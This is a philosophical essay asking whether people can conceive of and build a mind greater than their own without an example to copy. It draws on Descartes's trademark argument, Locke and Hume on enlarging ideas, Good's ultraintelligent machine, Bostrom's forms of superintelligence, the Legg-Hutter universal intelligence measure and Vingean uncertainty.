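# Can Humans Build a Mind Greater Than Their Own Without an Example to Copy?

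## The argument and its terms

A greater-than-human mind is one that outperforms people at intellectual work, such as proving theorems or designing machines. Whether people can build one is mostly an engineering question, but some objections draw on ideas much older than computers and have nothing to do with hardware or cost. Two of these concern the makers. The first is that people cannot build a greater mind because they have no example of one from which to get the idea. The second is that nothing can exceed its maker. The two are easy to confuse because both involve the same puzzle of where the extra intelligence would come from.

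The clearest modern statement of the puzzle is *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an undated essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his website, The Technium. He wrote it after 1997, since it discusses the chess match that IBM's computer Deep Blue won that year against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kelly uses "up-creation" to mean a lesser thing producing a greater one. The essay is about minds and their makers, but a separate Technium post, *Upcreation*, also applies the word to the way stars, termite mounds and the internet arise from simpler systems.

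Kelly begins by observing that puppets do not breathe and statues do not reproduce. He thinks cases like these have led people to believe that some of the maker's ability is lost in the making, so that it "feels intuitive" that a creation must be less than its maker. He does not accept this view as it stands, and mentions that schoolchildren use calculators to do arithmetic far beyond their own ability. But he thinks such cases leave the process unexplained, and he finds only two explanations on offer. Either the extra ability is new and came from a less capable process, as human minds came from evolution, or it already existed in some greater source, a designer or a universal mind, of which human intelligence is a reduced portion. The second explanation fits the intuition, because it means that the greater never comes from the lesser, but Kelly points out that it gives a programmer nothing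 to work with.

Kelly also warns that people confuse being able to "vaguely imagine" a mind greater than their own with being able to make one. Nobody, he says, has yet imagined in any detail how such a mind would be greater, and he raises the possibility that human minds fall below some threshold that the task requires. In his view, four billion years of life prove that lesser things can give rise to greater ones, but he calls it an act of faith to believe that people can give rise to every possible kind of mind. Enthusiasts tend to merge these two claims. His pessimism about machines rested on a record in which Deep Blue was the one promising case. That record is long out of date, but his warning about imagination does not depend on it.

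### The argument from the missing example

The first objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. *Conception premise.* Makers must conceive of a greater mind before they can make one.
2. *Exemplar premise.* People can conceive of a greater mind only if a real one exists to supply the idea.
3. *Absence premise.* No greater-than-human mind exists for people to draw on.

*Conclusion.* People cannot make a greater-than-human mind.

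An exemplar here is an existing thing of the kind in question, from which someone could take an idea or a design. A human brain is an exemplar of a mind, but not of a mind greater than human, so a defender of the third premise can accept that human brains exist.

The argument has three premises. To make a greater mind, people must be able to conceive of one. To conceive of one, they must have a real one to draw on. No such mind exists. It follows that people cannot conceive of a greater mind, and so cannot make one. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning between premises.

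No known text defends all three premises together. The numbered version is a reconstruction from parts that different people held, some of whom would have disliked the whole. Descartes came nearest in the tradition to the exemplar premise when he argued in the seventeenth century that certain ideas must have a real cause at least as great as what they represent. The British statistician I. J. Good held something close to the conception premise. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the founding paper on machines that outthink people, he held that designing such a machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Good accepted this version of the first premise but rejected the conclusion. He believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning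 as a contribution to the work.

The conclusion also lasts only as long as the third premise is true. If a greater mind appeared from any source and people could study it, the argument would give no reason to think they could not build another. The words "for people to draw on" matter because a superior intelligence in a galaxy that nobody can observe would give people no ideas.

### The creator-limit principle

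The second objection relies on the creator-limit principle, which holds that nothing made can have more intelligence than its maker had. If so, human makers cannot make a greater-than-human mind. The principle does not depend on whether the makers have ideas or examples to work from, or on how well they understand what they are doing.

The two objections reach the same conclusion, but a hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose aliens leave behind a machine far more intelligent than any human, and engineers on Earth take it apart and try to copy it. The absence premise is then false, so the first argument fails. The creator-limit principle could still be true, and if it is, the copy will be no more intelligent than the engineers, however accurately they reproduce the parts.

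If the copying instead succeeds, the engineers have made something more intelligent than they are, and the creator-limit principle is false. But their success does not weaken the first argument as it applies to a world that the travellers never visited. Its defender can say that the engineers succeeded because they had an original to copy, and that without one they would not have known where to begin. The two objections therefore need separate replies, since either can fail while the other stands.

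The argument from the missing example is about the first greater mind, but the creator-limit principle also applies at every later stage, including stages where the makers are machines. The principle therefore directly conflicts with the best-known prediction about greater-than-human intelligence, which Good also made.

### What "greater" means

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes this passage as the basic argument for what people now often call the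 singularity. If the creator-limit principle is true, none of the steps in Good's sequence can happen, because each machine is supposed to exceed its own designer.

Two features of the definition matter for both objections. One is the word "all". Machines have long beaten people in single fields. Good himself gave computers the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and left imagination to people, and Deep Blue later beat the world's best chess player. Good had in mind a machine that is greater than people in every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used nearly as wide a standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", expressly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote his definition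 in full in the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject. The absence premise needs a standard this wide because machines that beat people in a single field already exist.

The other feature is the phrase "any man however clever", which compares the machine with individual people. A machine might do better physics than any living physicist and still fall short of the whole profession, with its laboratories, journals and division of labour. Good's next step does not account for this difference. Large teams design computers using techniques developed by earlier teams, and a machine that outdoes every individual engineer does not necessarily outdo ten thousand of them working together. To get the explosion, Good needs either a machine that surpasses the team or many copies of one that surpasses each of its members.

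The creator-limit principle has the same ambiguity, because "maker" can mean one person or everyone who contributed. If it means everyone, the principle allows a machine more intelligent than any single designer, as long as it is not more intelligent than all of them combined. A believer in the principle could then accept an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. To rule that machine out, the believer has to compare it with individuals, and then say which individual counts as the maker of something that thousands of people built.

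Bostrom later divided superintelligence, his word for intellect well above the human level across many general fields, into three forms.

- *Speed.* The system does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a software copy of a human brain on fast hardware: at ten thousand times the normal rate, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- *Collective.* The system consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. More members improve it, and so does better organisation. Bostrom measures it against the early twenty-first century, so present-day humanity does not qualify, however well it compares with the Pleistocene.
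- *Quality.* The system is at least as fast as a human mind and much better in kind, so that it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom explains this form by analogy with the difference between human beings and other animals.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares the forms of superintelligence to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The guide also suggests that the collective form is mainly a means of getting speed or quality and may not be a separate kind of superiority. That seems right for single tasks, though the guide acknowledges that a group can combine a variety of knowledge and approaches that one person lacks.

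The division affects how strong the exemplar premise must be. A speed superintelligence is by definition a human mind that runs faster, and we already have human minds to study. To cover that case, the premise must be that people cannot conceive of even a familiar thing sped up without having met an instance. A defender who finds this too strong can restrict the premise to quality superintelligence, where the intended mind differs from ours in more than speed, but the narrower conclusion then leaves open whether humans could build the other two forms.

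### Outline and working conceptions

The word "conceive" needs the most care, because people can conceive of something without knowing how to build it. Anyone can, without training, think of a bridge twice as long as the longest one now standing. The idea is definite enough that a person could check whether a given bridge fits it by measuring. To build such a bridge, however, a contractor would need drawings that specify the shape of the deck, the grade of the steel, the depth of the foundations and the order of assembly, along with calculations showing that the bridge will stand in a high wind.

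The thought about length is an outline conception, an idea that identifies a thing by description without specifying how it works. The drawings express a working conception, an idea detailed enough to build the thing from. "A mind better than ours at every task" is an outline conception of a greater mind. Kelly warns that people who have only an outline conception talk as if they had a working one. Good's abstract involves both. He sought a working conception of the first machine, which is why he wanted a theory of the brain, and he expected that people would probably build it in their own image. Machines would design the later ones, and Good asked who he was to guess "what principles they will devise". He could describe the later machines as better than the first without knowing how they would work.

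The word appears in both the conception premise and the exemplar premise and can have either sense in each, so the argument has four versions.

| Conception that making requires (premise 1) | Conception that requires a real example (premise 2) | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Outline | Yes |
| Working | Working | Yes |
| Working | Outline | Yes, if anyone with a working conception also has the outline |
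| Outline | Working | No |

The third version has a condition because a person might have complete drawings of a machine without realising that it would be more intelligent than people. If the makers do realise this, their detailed idea includes the bare one, so whatever prevents the bare idea also prevents the detailed one. Good's demand for an understanding of the brain would combine with Descartes's claim about ideas to form this version, if someone extended that claim to minds greater than ours. The version is valid, but its defender must accept that even the phrase "a mind better than ours at every task" would mean nothing to people unless such a mind existed.

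In the fourth version, the first premise requires only that makers have some idea of what they want to build, and the second requires only that a detailed design come from a real example. Each premise is easier to accept in this sense than in the other premise's sense, and someone who hears the argument quickly may well accept both. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because lacking an example deprives the makers only of a detailed design, which the first premise doesn't require.

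## Does the idea of a greater mind need a real example?

People have ideas of many things that do not exist, such as sirens and winged horses. A defender of the exemplar premise therefore has to explain why the idea of a greater mind is different. The best explanation available comes from an argument about God in the third part of René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2004). Descartes argued that his idea of God represents something so great that only God could have caused the idea. If the same reasoning covered every mind greater than ours, the exemplar premise would follow.

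By this stage, Descartes has set aside everything he can doubt and is certain only that he exists and thinks. He has only his own ideas to help him find out whether anything else exists. Some of them, such as the feeling of a fire's warmth, come to him whether he wants them or not, but so do dreams, which come from inside him. Even ideas that do come from outside may be poor likenesses. His eyes give him the idea of a very small sun, while astronomical reasoning gives him the idea of a sun many times larger than the earth. He therefore turns from how his ideas reach him to how much they represent.

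### Reality in things and in ideas

His argument depends on two technical terms. *Formal reality* is the reality a thing has because it exists. *Objective reality* is the reality an idea has because of what it represents. The second term misleads modern readers, since "objective" here refers to the object of a thought, whether or not that object exists. Bennett avoids the problem by translating the terms as "intrinsic" and "representative" reality. As events in a mind, the thought of a stone and the thought of God have the same formal reality, but the thought of God has far more objective reality.

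Descartes also believes that reality comes in degrees. Qualities, which he calls modes, have the least, because a shape or a mood can exist only as the shape or mood of something. Finite substances, such as stones and human minds, have more. An infinite substance, God, has the most. An idea's degree of objective reality depends on the rank of what it represents, so the idea of a dragon has as much as the idea of a horse, because both represent finite substances.

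Descartes's *causal adequacy principle* is that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He thinks reason makes this obvious, since an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and any surplus would have to come from nothing. He allows two ways for a cause to contain a feature of its effect. It contains the feature *formally* if it has that very feature, as a fire that heats a pan is itself hot. It contains the feature *eminently* if it has something of a higher order that can produce that feature, as God can make things hot without being hot.

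Descartes then extends the principle to ideas, arguing that the cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality. One idea may come from another, but he thinks the chain must end in something that is not an idea and that really has what the ideas only represent. He compares ideas to pictures, which can fall short of their originals but cannot surpass them. Accepting that comparison for all ideas of minds comes close to accepting the exemplar premise.

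### The trademark argument

With these principles, Descartes argues for the existence of God as follows.

1. He has an idea of God, meaning an infinite, independent, supremely intelligent and supremely powerful substance that created everything else.
2. This idea has the objective reality that belongs to an infinite substance.
3. The cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality.
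4. Descartes is a finite substance, so he does not have that much reality, either formally or eminently.
5. Something other than Descartes must therefore have caused the idea, and that cause must be infinite.
6. So God exists.

Descartes also argues that the idea of God is innate. He says it did not come through the senses, because it has never arrived unexpectedly as sensations do, and that he did not invent it, because he cannot add anything to it or take anything away. He concludes that God placed it in him as a "mark of the craftsman stamped on his work", which is why philosophers call this the trademark argument.

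Descartes surveys his other ideas before he gets to God, and this survey matters more to the exemplar premise than his conclusion does. He thinks he could have produced his ideas of bodies himself. He finds substance, duration and number in his own case, and size and shape are only modes, which a substance like him may contain eminently. Even if the world contained no animals, other people or angels, he could have assembled his ideas of them from his ideas of himself, of bodies and of God.

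Descartes and his critics understood an angel as a created mind more perfect than a human one. The Third Meditation therefore covers almost exactly the case at issue, a mind greater than ours but not infinite, and Descartes rejects the exemplar premise for such a mind. Bennett's 2006 edition, *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies*, collects criticisms from several of his contemporaries along with his answers. One group pointed out that a person can form the idea of an angel although no angel produced it, and Descartes replied that he entirely agreed.

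A defender of the argument from the missing example might answer that the idea of God is one of the ingredients, so people still need a real greater mind. But if God exists and supplies the idea, people have a greater mind to draw on, and the absence premise is false. Anyone who takes the exemplar premise from Descartes also takes on his argument that the greatest possible mind exists.

### The intricate machine

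Descartes did not think that inventions need an example to copy either. He explained why in his reply to Johannes Caterus, a Dutch theologian who had objected that objective reality is only a label. Caterus argued that thinking of a thing does nothing real to it, so there is nothing for a cause to explain. *From Objection I (Caterus)*, by Caterus and Descartes, presents the exchange in the traditional vocabulary.

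Descartes asked Caterus to suppose that someone has the idea of a highly intricate machine, and said we could reasonably ask where the intricacy came from. Saying that the mind produces its own thoughts explains why the person has a thought, but not why it is a thought of this particular design. Descartes listed three possible causes. The person may have seen a real machine of that design, may know a great deal about mechanics, or may have an intelligence subtle enough to invent the machine without previous knowledge. He used the example again in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644, translated by Bennett in 2008), where the person has either seen such a machine or thought it up through skill or brilliance.

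Only someone who has seen the machine has an exemplar. But in every case Descartes requires a cause that contains, formally or eminently, all the intricacy in the idea, and he allows that an inventor's mind can be such a cause. Since the inventor's mind contains no actual gears, it presumably contains the design eminently, as knowledge or ingenuity from which the design can come.

The richer an idea is, the more its cause must contain. Descartes says that if someone had the idea of a machine with every imaginable intricacy, the idea must have come from a cause in which all that intricacy really existed. An objector could try to argue from this that the full design of a greater mind would contain more than any human mind contains, even eminently.

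It is hard to say how much a mind contains eminently without first finding out what it can produce. In the definitions he added to his replies, Descartes says that a thing contains something eminently when it is great enough to fill the role of something that matches our idea. By that definition, saying that engineers do not eminently contain the design of a greater mind is close to saying that they could not come up with it, which is what the objector set out to prove. Pierre Gassendi, a French philosopher who wrote the fifth set of objections, similarly complained that crediting a cause with a feature "in a higher form" only means that the cause lacks the feature but can produce it.

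The example also shows that an idea's intricacy depends on how much detail it contains. A child can think of a machine more intricate than any that now exists. That thought is about great intricacy but contains little of it, so by Descartes's principle it needs no remarkable cause. The idea of a mind better than ours at every task is a thought of the same kind.

### Hobbes and Mersenne

Thomas Hobbes, who wrote the third set of objections, questioned the ranking on which the whole argument rests. He asked whether one thing can be more real than another, and said that if Descartes thought so, he should explain it clearly. Descartes repeated the ranking of modes, finite substances and infinite substance, and called it self-evident. That is a poor reply to a request for an explanation, and without the ranking there is no reason to think that the idea of God needs a greater cause than the idea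 of a stone.

Hobbes also denied that people have any idea of God. He compared them to a man born blind who knows that something warms him, hears people call it "fire" and concludes that fire exists, but has no idea of its shape or colour. Hobbes thought that people likewise reason from one cause to an earlier one until they suppose a first cause, which they call "God" without having an idea of it. Descartes replied that Hobbes was restricting the word "idea" to mental pictures, whereas he himself used it for anything the mind perceives, including what it works out by reasoning.

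They agree about what the blind man has but not about whether to call it an idea. He has an outline conception of fire as the thing that warms him. This is enough for him to find the hearth and to be right or wrong about whether a fire is burning in the next room, but not enough for him to paint one. Hobbes's example supports the exemplar premise if the premise means that people cannot picture a greater mind, but people can know what they are talking about without picturing it.

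In the second set of objections, a group around the French friar and mathematician Marin Mersenne gave a rival account of where the idea of God comes from. They argued that a person who finds some degree of perfection in himself can think of a higher degree, and so on to infinity, just as someone who knew only one degree of heat could think of further degrees. They concluded that people can form the idea of a supreme being from what they find in themselves, even if no such being exists. They added that Descartes might have got the idea from books or friends.

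Descartes answered the last point by asking where the friends had got the idea. To the main point he replied that people could form the idea without knowing that God exists, but could not form it if God did not exist, because the power to form it comes from God. He used counting as an example. He could see that he would never reach a largest number, and so that a number greater than any he would ever think of is thinkable. He inferred that his power to recognise this came from a being more perfect than himself, not that an infinite number exists.

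### Gassendi, Locke and Hume on enlarging ideas

Gassendi worked out the rival account in more detail. In his account, people admire long life, power, knowledge and goodness in one another, enlarge these qualities as far as they can, and combine them. He mentions Pandora, the woman of Greek myth who received a perfection from each of the gods. Someone might admire one person's wisdom, another's justice and another's health, imagine a person who had all three, and then remove the limits from each quality. People form their ideas of the perfect republic and the perfect orator the same way.

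His most useful example is the ancient philosophers who believed in infinitely many worlds. They got the idea by multiplying the one world they could see, and nobody supposes that infinitely many worlds caused it. Descartes replied that he infers a thing's existence from an idea only when nothing else could have caused the idea. He thought only the idea of God meets this condition, so the exemplar requirement applies to no other idea.

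Gassendi did not think people could form a genuine idea of God by enlarging human qualities. He said this would be like trying to form a genuine idea of an elephant by studying a tick on its skin. His comparison helps the objector more than most of what Descartes wrote. Someone who had seen only ticks could think of an animal a million times heavier, and could use scales to check whether an animal fit that description, but would have no reason to think it had a trunk. Enlarging an idea can show how far a thing exceeds what we know, but may show nothing about its structure.

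John Locke made enlargement part of a general theory of the mind. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689), he holds that all ideas come from experience, either of the outside world or of the mind's own activity. In his chapter on ideas of substances, he applies this to God, saying that people get the ideas of knowledge, power and happiness from themselves, enlarge each with the idea of infinity, and combine them. For example, someone who knows a few things can form the idea of knowing twice as many, and can keep doubling it for as long as he can add to a number. He can also form the idea of knowing each thing more completely.

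A person can understand the idea of a greater mind without knowing what a unit of intelligence would be, though it may seem odd to double a mind as if it were a length. In his chapter *Of Infinity*, Locke says that "finite" and "infinite" apply first to things with parts, such as space, duration and number, which grow when something is added to them. He thought that people call God's wisdom infinite in a more figurative sense, referring to the number of things it extends to. The same approach works for a finite mind, since people can understand a greater mind as one that solves every problem they can solve and many that they cannot.

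David Hume gave the same account of the idea of God in the second section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that people form it by reflecting on their own minds and increasing without limit the goodness and wisdom they find there. Hume's general rule was that every simple idea copies an earlier sensation or feeling. Complex ideas need no originals of their own, because the mind can combine simple ones freely, as when it joins the ideas of gold and a mountain to form the idea of a golden mountain. The idea of a mind that learns faster, remembers more and makes fewer mistakes is complex, and everyone already has the simpler ideas that make it up, so even this strict theory does not support the exemplar premise.

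Hume also found an exception to his own rule. He imagined a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If the man sees all the other shades of blue arranged from deepest to lightest, he will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume thought the man could supply the missing shade from his imagination. He admitted that this counts against the rule but considered the case too unusual to make him give the rule up.

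The missing shade is only partly like a greater mind. It lies between two shades that the man has seen, whereas a greater-than-human mind lies beyond the top of the series, and people can often fill a gap in a series more reliably than they can extend it. But Hume asks for much more than the idea of a greater mind requires, because the man has to imagine the shade itself. If he only had to think of "the shade between these two", nobody would doubt that he could.

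Hume also conceded, in the objector's favor, that other beings may have senses we cannot conceive of because we have never had the sensations. A greater mind might similarly have a faculty that no human has in any degree, and enlarging human faculties would never lead to it. We could still refer to it as a faculty that people lack and describe what it lets its owner do, much as Hobbes's blind man refers to fire.

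### Does Descartes's reply apply to a finite mind?

Descartes objected to all accounts of this kind. In the Third Meditation he denies that people get the idea of the infinite by negating the finite, the way they get the idea of darkness by negating light. He thinks the idea of the infinite comes first. When he doubts or wants something, he recognises that he lacks something, and he asks how he could recognise this without the idea of a more perfect being to compare himself with. He similarly asked Gassendi how people could enlarge the perfections they see around them unless they already had the idea of something greater.

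This reply has some force in the case of God. Repeatedly doubling a finite quantity never makes it infinite, so someone who claims to have built the idea of God by enlargement may have brought in the idea of the infinite at the last step. In his exchange with Caterus, Descartes reserves the word "infinite" for what has no limits of any kind. He calls the series of numbers "indefinite" because it lacks a limit in only one respect.

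A greater-than-human mind need not be infinite in either sense. It may forget things, make mistakes and fail at some problems, as long as it does better than we do. We can get from the idea of our own mind to the idea of such a mind in a finite number of steps, perhaps only one. Descartes himself told Mersenne's group that the idea of God's intellect differs from the idea of ours only as the idea of an infinite number differs from that of 2 or 4. By the same comparison, the idea of a finite greater intellect would differ from the idea of ours as the idea of 8 differs from that of 4. He told Hobbes that everyone gets the idea of understanding from their own case and can extend it indefinitely.

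Descartes's point about recognising a lack does not require an infinite standard either. Gassendi objected that a hungry man wants bread although bread is not more perfect than he is. Descartes replied that the relevant comparison is between the man's state when he needs bread and his better state when he does not. Both states belong to the same finite man. A mathematician who cannot find a proof can likewise compare her position with last year's, when she was stuck on a problem she has since solved. She understands more than she used to, so she knows what it is for one mind to understand more than another, and she can think of a mind that surpasses hers in the same way.

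In the Third Meditation, Descartes also considers whether he might have God's perfections in potential form, since his knowledge keeps growing. He gives three reasons why this could not explain his idea of God: God has nothing merely potential in him, knowledge that grows forever never becomes infinite, and only something actual can cause an idea. The first two reasons depend on what is special about God. The third applies to any idea, but people's ability to understand, count and compare is already actual, and they need nothing more to form the idea of a somewhat greater mind.

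Descartes also insisted in his reply that people would not have the power to enlarge ideas if they had not been created by God. Further examples of enlargement cannot refute this, since he would trace each of them to the same power. But the claim does not help show that people cannot conceive of a greater mind, because they have the power whether it came from God or from some other source.

People can think of a building taller than the tallest one standing, or of a runner faster than the current record holder. This counts against a modern defender who leaves God out and maintains that every step upward requires an example of what lies one step higher. The defender needs a reason why intelligence is an exception. Hume's unknown senses suggest one, since a greater mind may differ from ours in kind and not only in degree. But this shows only that our idea of such a mind may leave out how it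 works, not that we cannot have the idea.

### The dilemma

Descartes and the objector both assume that if people have the idea of a greater mind, a real one must exist to supply it. Descartes, who applied this only to God, starts from having the idea and concludes that God exists. The objector starts from the claim that no greater mind exists and concludes that people do not have the idea. Both inferences are valid, so which one we should draw depends on whether we have better reason to believe that we have the idea or that no greater mind exists.

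The following three statements cannot all be true.

- People have the idea of a mind greater than their own.
- People can have that idea only if a real greater mind exists to supply it.
- No greater-than-human mind exists for people to draw on.

It is hard to deny that people have the idea of a greater mind. Good and Bostrom both defined a greater-than-human intellect, and people understand their definitions well enough to see that Deep Blue, which could only play chess, meets neither. The objector needs the idea too, because the absence premise is that there are no greater-than-human minds, and someone who didn't understand those words couldn't claim this.

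If people have the idea of a greater mind, then either the exemplar premise or the absence premise is false, so the argument fails. A religious believer may prefer to reject the absence premise. The evidence about how people enlarge and combine ideas counts against the exemplar premise, whether or not God exists.

The objector's best response is to grant that people have an outline conception of a greater mind, but to say that the exemplar premise was always about working conceptions. Kelly's warning about people who can only "vaguely imagine" such a mind fits this version well. So does Locke's remark in the *Essay* that spirits more perfect than we are must have a better way of sharing their thoughts than speech, but that people have no idea how it works because they have no experience of anything like it. The dilemma does not refute this version, because the objector can now deny that people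 have a working conception of a greater mind and still understand every word of the argument.

The retreat creates two problems for the objector. First, the objector must now also read the conception premise as a claim about working conceptions, since otherwise the conclusion does not follow. Second, the objector loses Descartes's support, because the inventor of the intricate machine has a detailed idea of something he has never seen. The objector must then explain why knowledge and ingenuity can take the place of an example in mechanics but not in the design of minds. If the objector relies on Descartes's requirement that the inventor contain the whole design at least eminently, the complaint becomes that people are not great enough to be the cause, rather than that they lack an example. That complaint is close to the creator-limit principle.

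## How much can be known of a mind beyond our own?

People can say a good deal about a mind greater than their own without coming close to designing one. They can define a scale on which it would rank above them and predict some of what it would achieve. This goes beyond the bare description "a mind better than ours at every task", which a defender of the exemplar premise could say barely counts as conceiving of a greater mind. Several critics object that the description makes no sense, because there is no single quantity that a greater mind would have more of.

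### A scale with room at the top

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is little use for measuring a machine whose senses and abilities are unlike ours. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure for any system at all. They began with the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

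Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, including a person at a keyboard.
- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with a new observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The environments may involve chance.
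- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K(μ)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen standard computer.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight that the environment receives. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- *Υ(π)*, the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

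The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but people who set intelligence tests would mark that answer wrong.

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. Legg and Hutter discuss all three, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose the complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, which gives weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, and that an agent can earn at most 1 in each environment.

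| Agent | Alternation (1/4) | Slide (1/8) | Chess (1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Best existing agent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.338 |
| Imagined better agent | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Upper limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.406 |

The specialist comes last although it plays perfect chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked. The fourth row describes an agent that does not exist, but anyone can see, without knowing how it works, that it would rank above the third.

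Legg and Hutter could rank only a few simple programs on the full scale. They did not know where a human would rank, and thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. But wherever a person ranks, a higher rank is possible if they ever miss a pattern that a slightly better agent would have used without doing worse elsewhere.

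The measure has serious weaknesses. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes a practical test hard to build. Changing the standard computer changes the weights, which can reverse the ranking of two agents, and Legg and Hutter knew of no elegant way to prevent this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. These problems matter when each of two agents does better than the other in some environments. An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some ranks higher under any positive weights.

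### An agent that nobody could have copied

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by assuming it could be in any environment in E, with simpler ones more probable, and updates these probabilities as it receives observations and rewards. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's top score follows from how the measure was built, because Legg and Hutter derived it from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

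No computer could run AIXI, since it would need to know the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Even with those numbers, working through all the possible futures would take far too much computation. Hutter therefore cannot have got the idea from a real example. He combined existing ideas about probability, computation and reward, much as Hume thought people combine the ideas of gold and a mountain to imagine a golden mountain.

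AIXI also falls between an outline conception and a working one. Its equations specify how it would choose every action, which is far more detailed than "better than ours at every task", but an engineer could not build it from them. People can apparently know a great deal about how a greater mind would choose without having a method that a real machine could run.

### Predicting the result without the moves

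Novelists face a different limit. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) later said that writers of technically careful science fiction faced "an opaque wall across the future". They could extrapolate until greater minds appeared in the story, but could not work out what those minds would do.

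*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the website Arbital, where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. So if it plays better than you, you cannot always predict its moves. Another Arbital page, *Vinge's Principle*, adds that this applies to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it to see what it does. But you can still be confident that Deep Blue will win, and the stronger you think it is, the more confident you should be of the result and the less confident of the moves.

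You can know more about how a chess game against Deep Blue will end than about Deep Blue's next move. Suppose you write down a probability for every legal move before each of its turns, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you should suspect that it has found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. These judgements are consistent because you cannot calculate where a long series of moves will lead, so your probabilities for single moves do not include everything you believe about the game.

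Predicting that a program will win requires separate evidence, such as a record of wins or an understanding of how it searches for moves. Deep Blue's programmers had both. The unpredictability of a greater mind's moves disappears in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no mind could improve on it.

People can also often identify limits on what a greater mind could do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces. Some limits apply to any mind. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a ball in a pinball machine. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks the ball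 bounces off. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than to the width of an atom, no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce. A rough idea of a greater mind can include such limits, which help distinguish it from an all-knowing one.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on The Technium, that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately, so "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". If intelligence could be measured on a single scale, he says, scientists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, but they have no evidence of any such order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. Kelly would call most artificial minds different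 from ours rather than greater.

Kelly is right that many minds cannot be ranked. To say how much a human mind exceeds a squirrel's, we would have to weigh memory for acorns against skill with language, and the choice of weights is open to dispute. But we don't need weights to say that one mind exceeds another if it is at least as good at every kind of thinking and better at some. Good's definition describes such a mind, because it requires a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. Kelly makes the same kind of comparison when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", and his prediction can be true or false only if that comparison is meaningful.

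Different abilities also tend to be more correlated than his argument suggests. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story in which a character discusses the Elo rating, a single number based on a chess player's results. She grants that the difference between two players consists of many small differences in skill, but says that most of them favor the higher-rated player. A weaker player may handle some positions better and still lose nearly every game.

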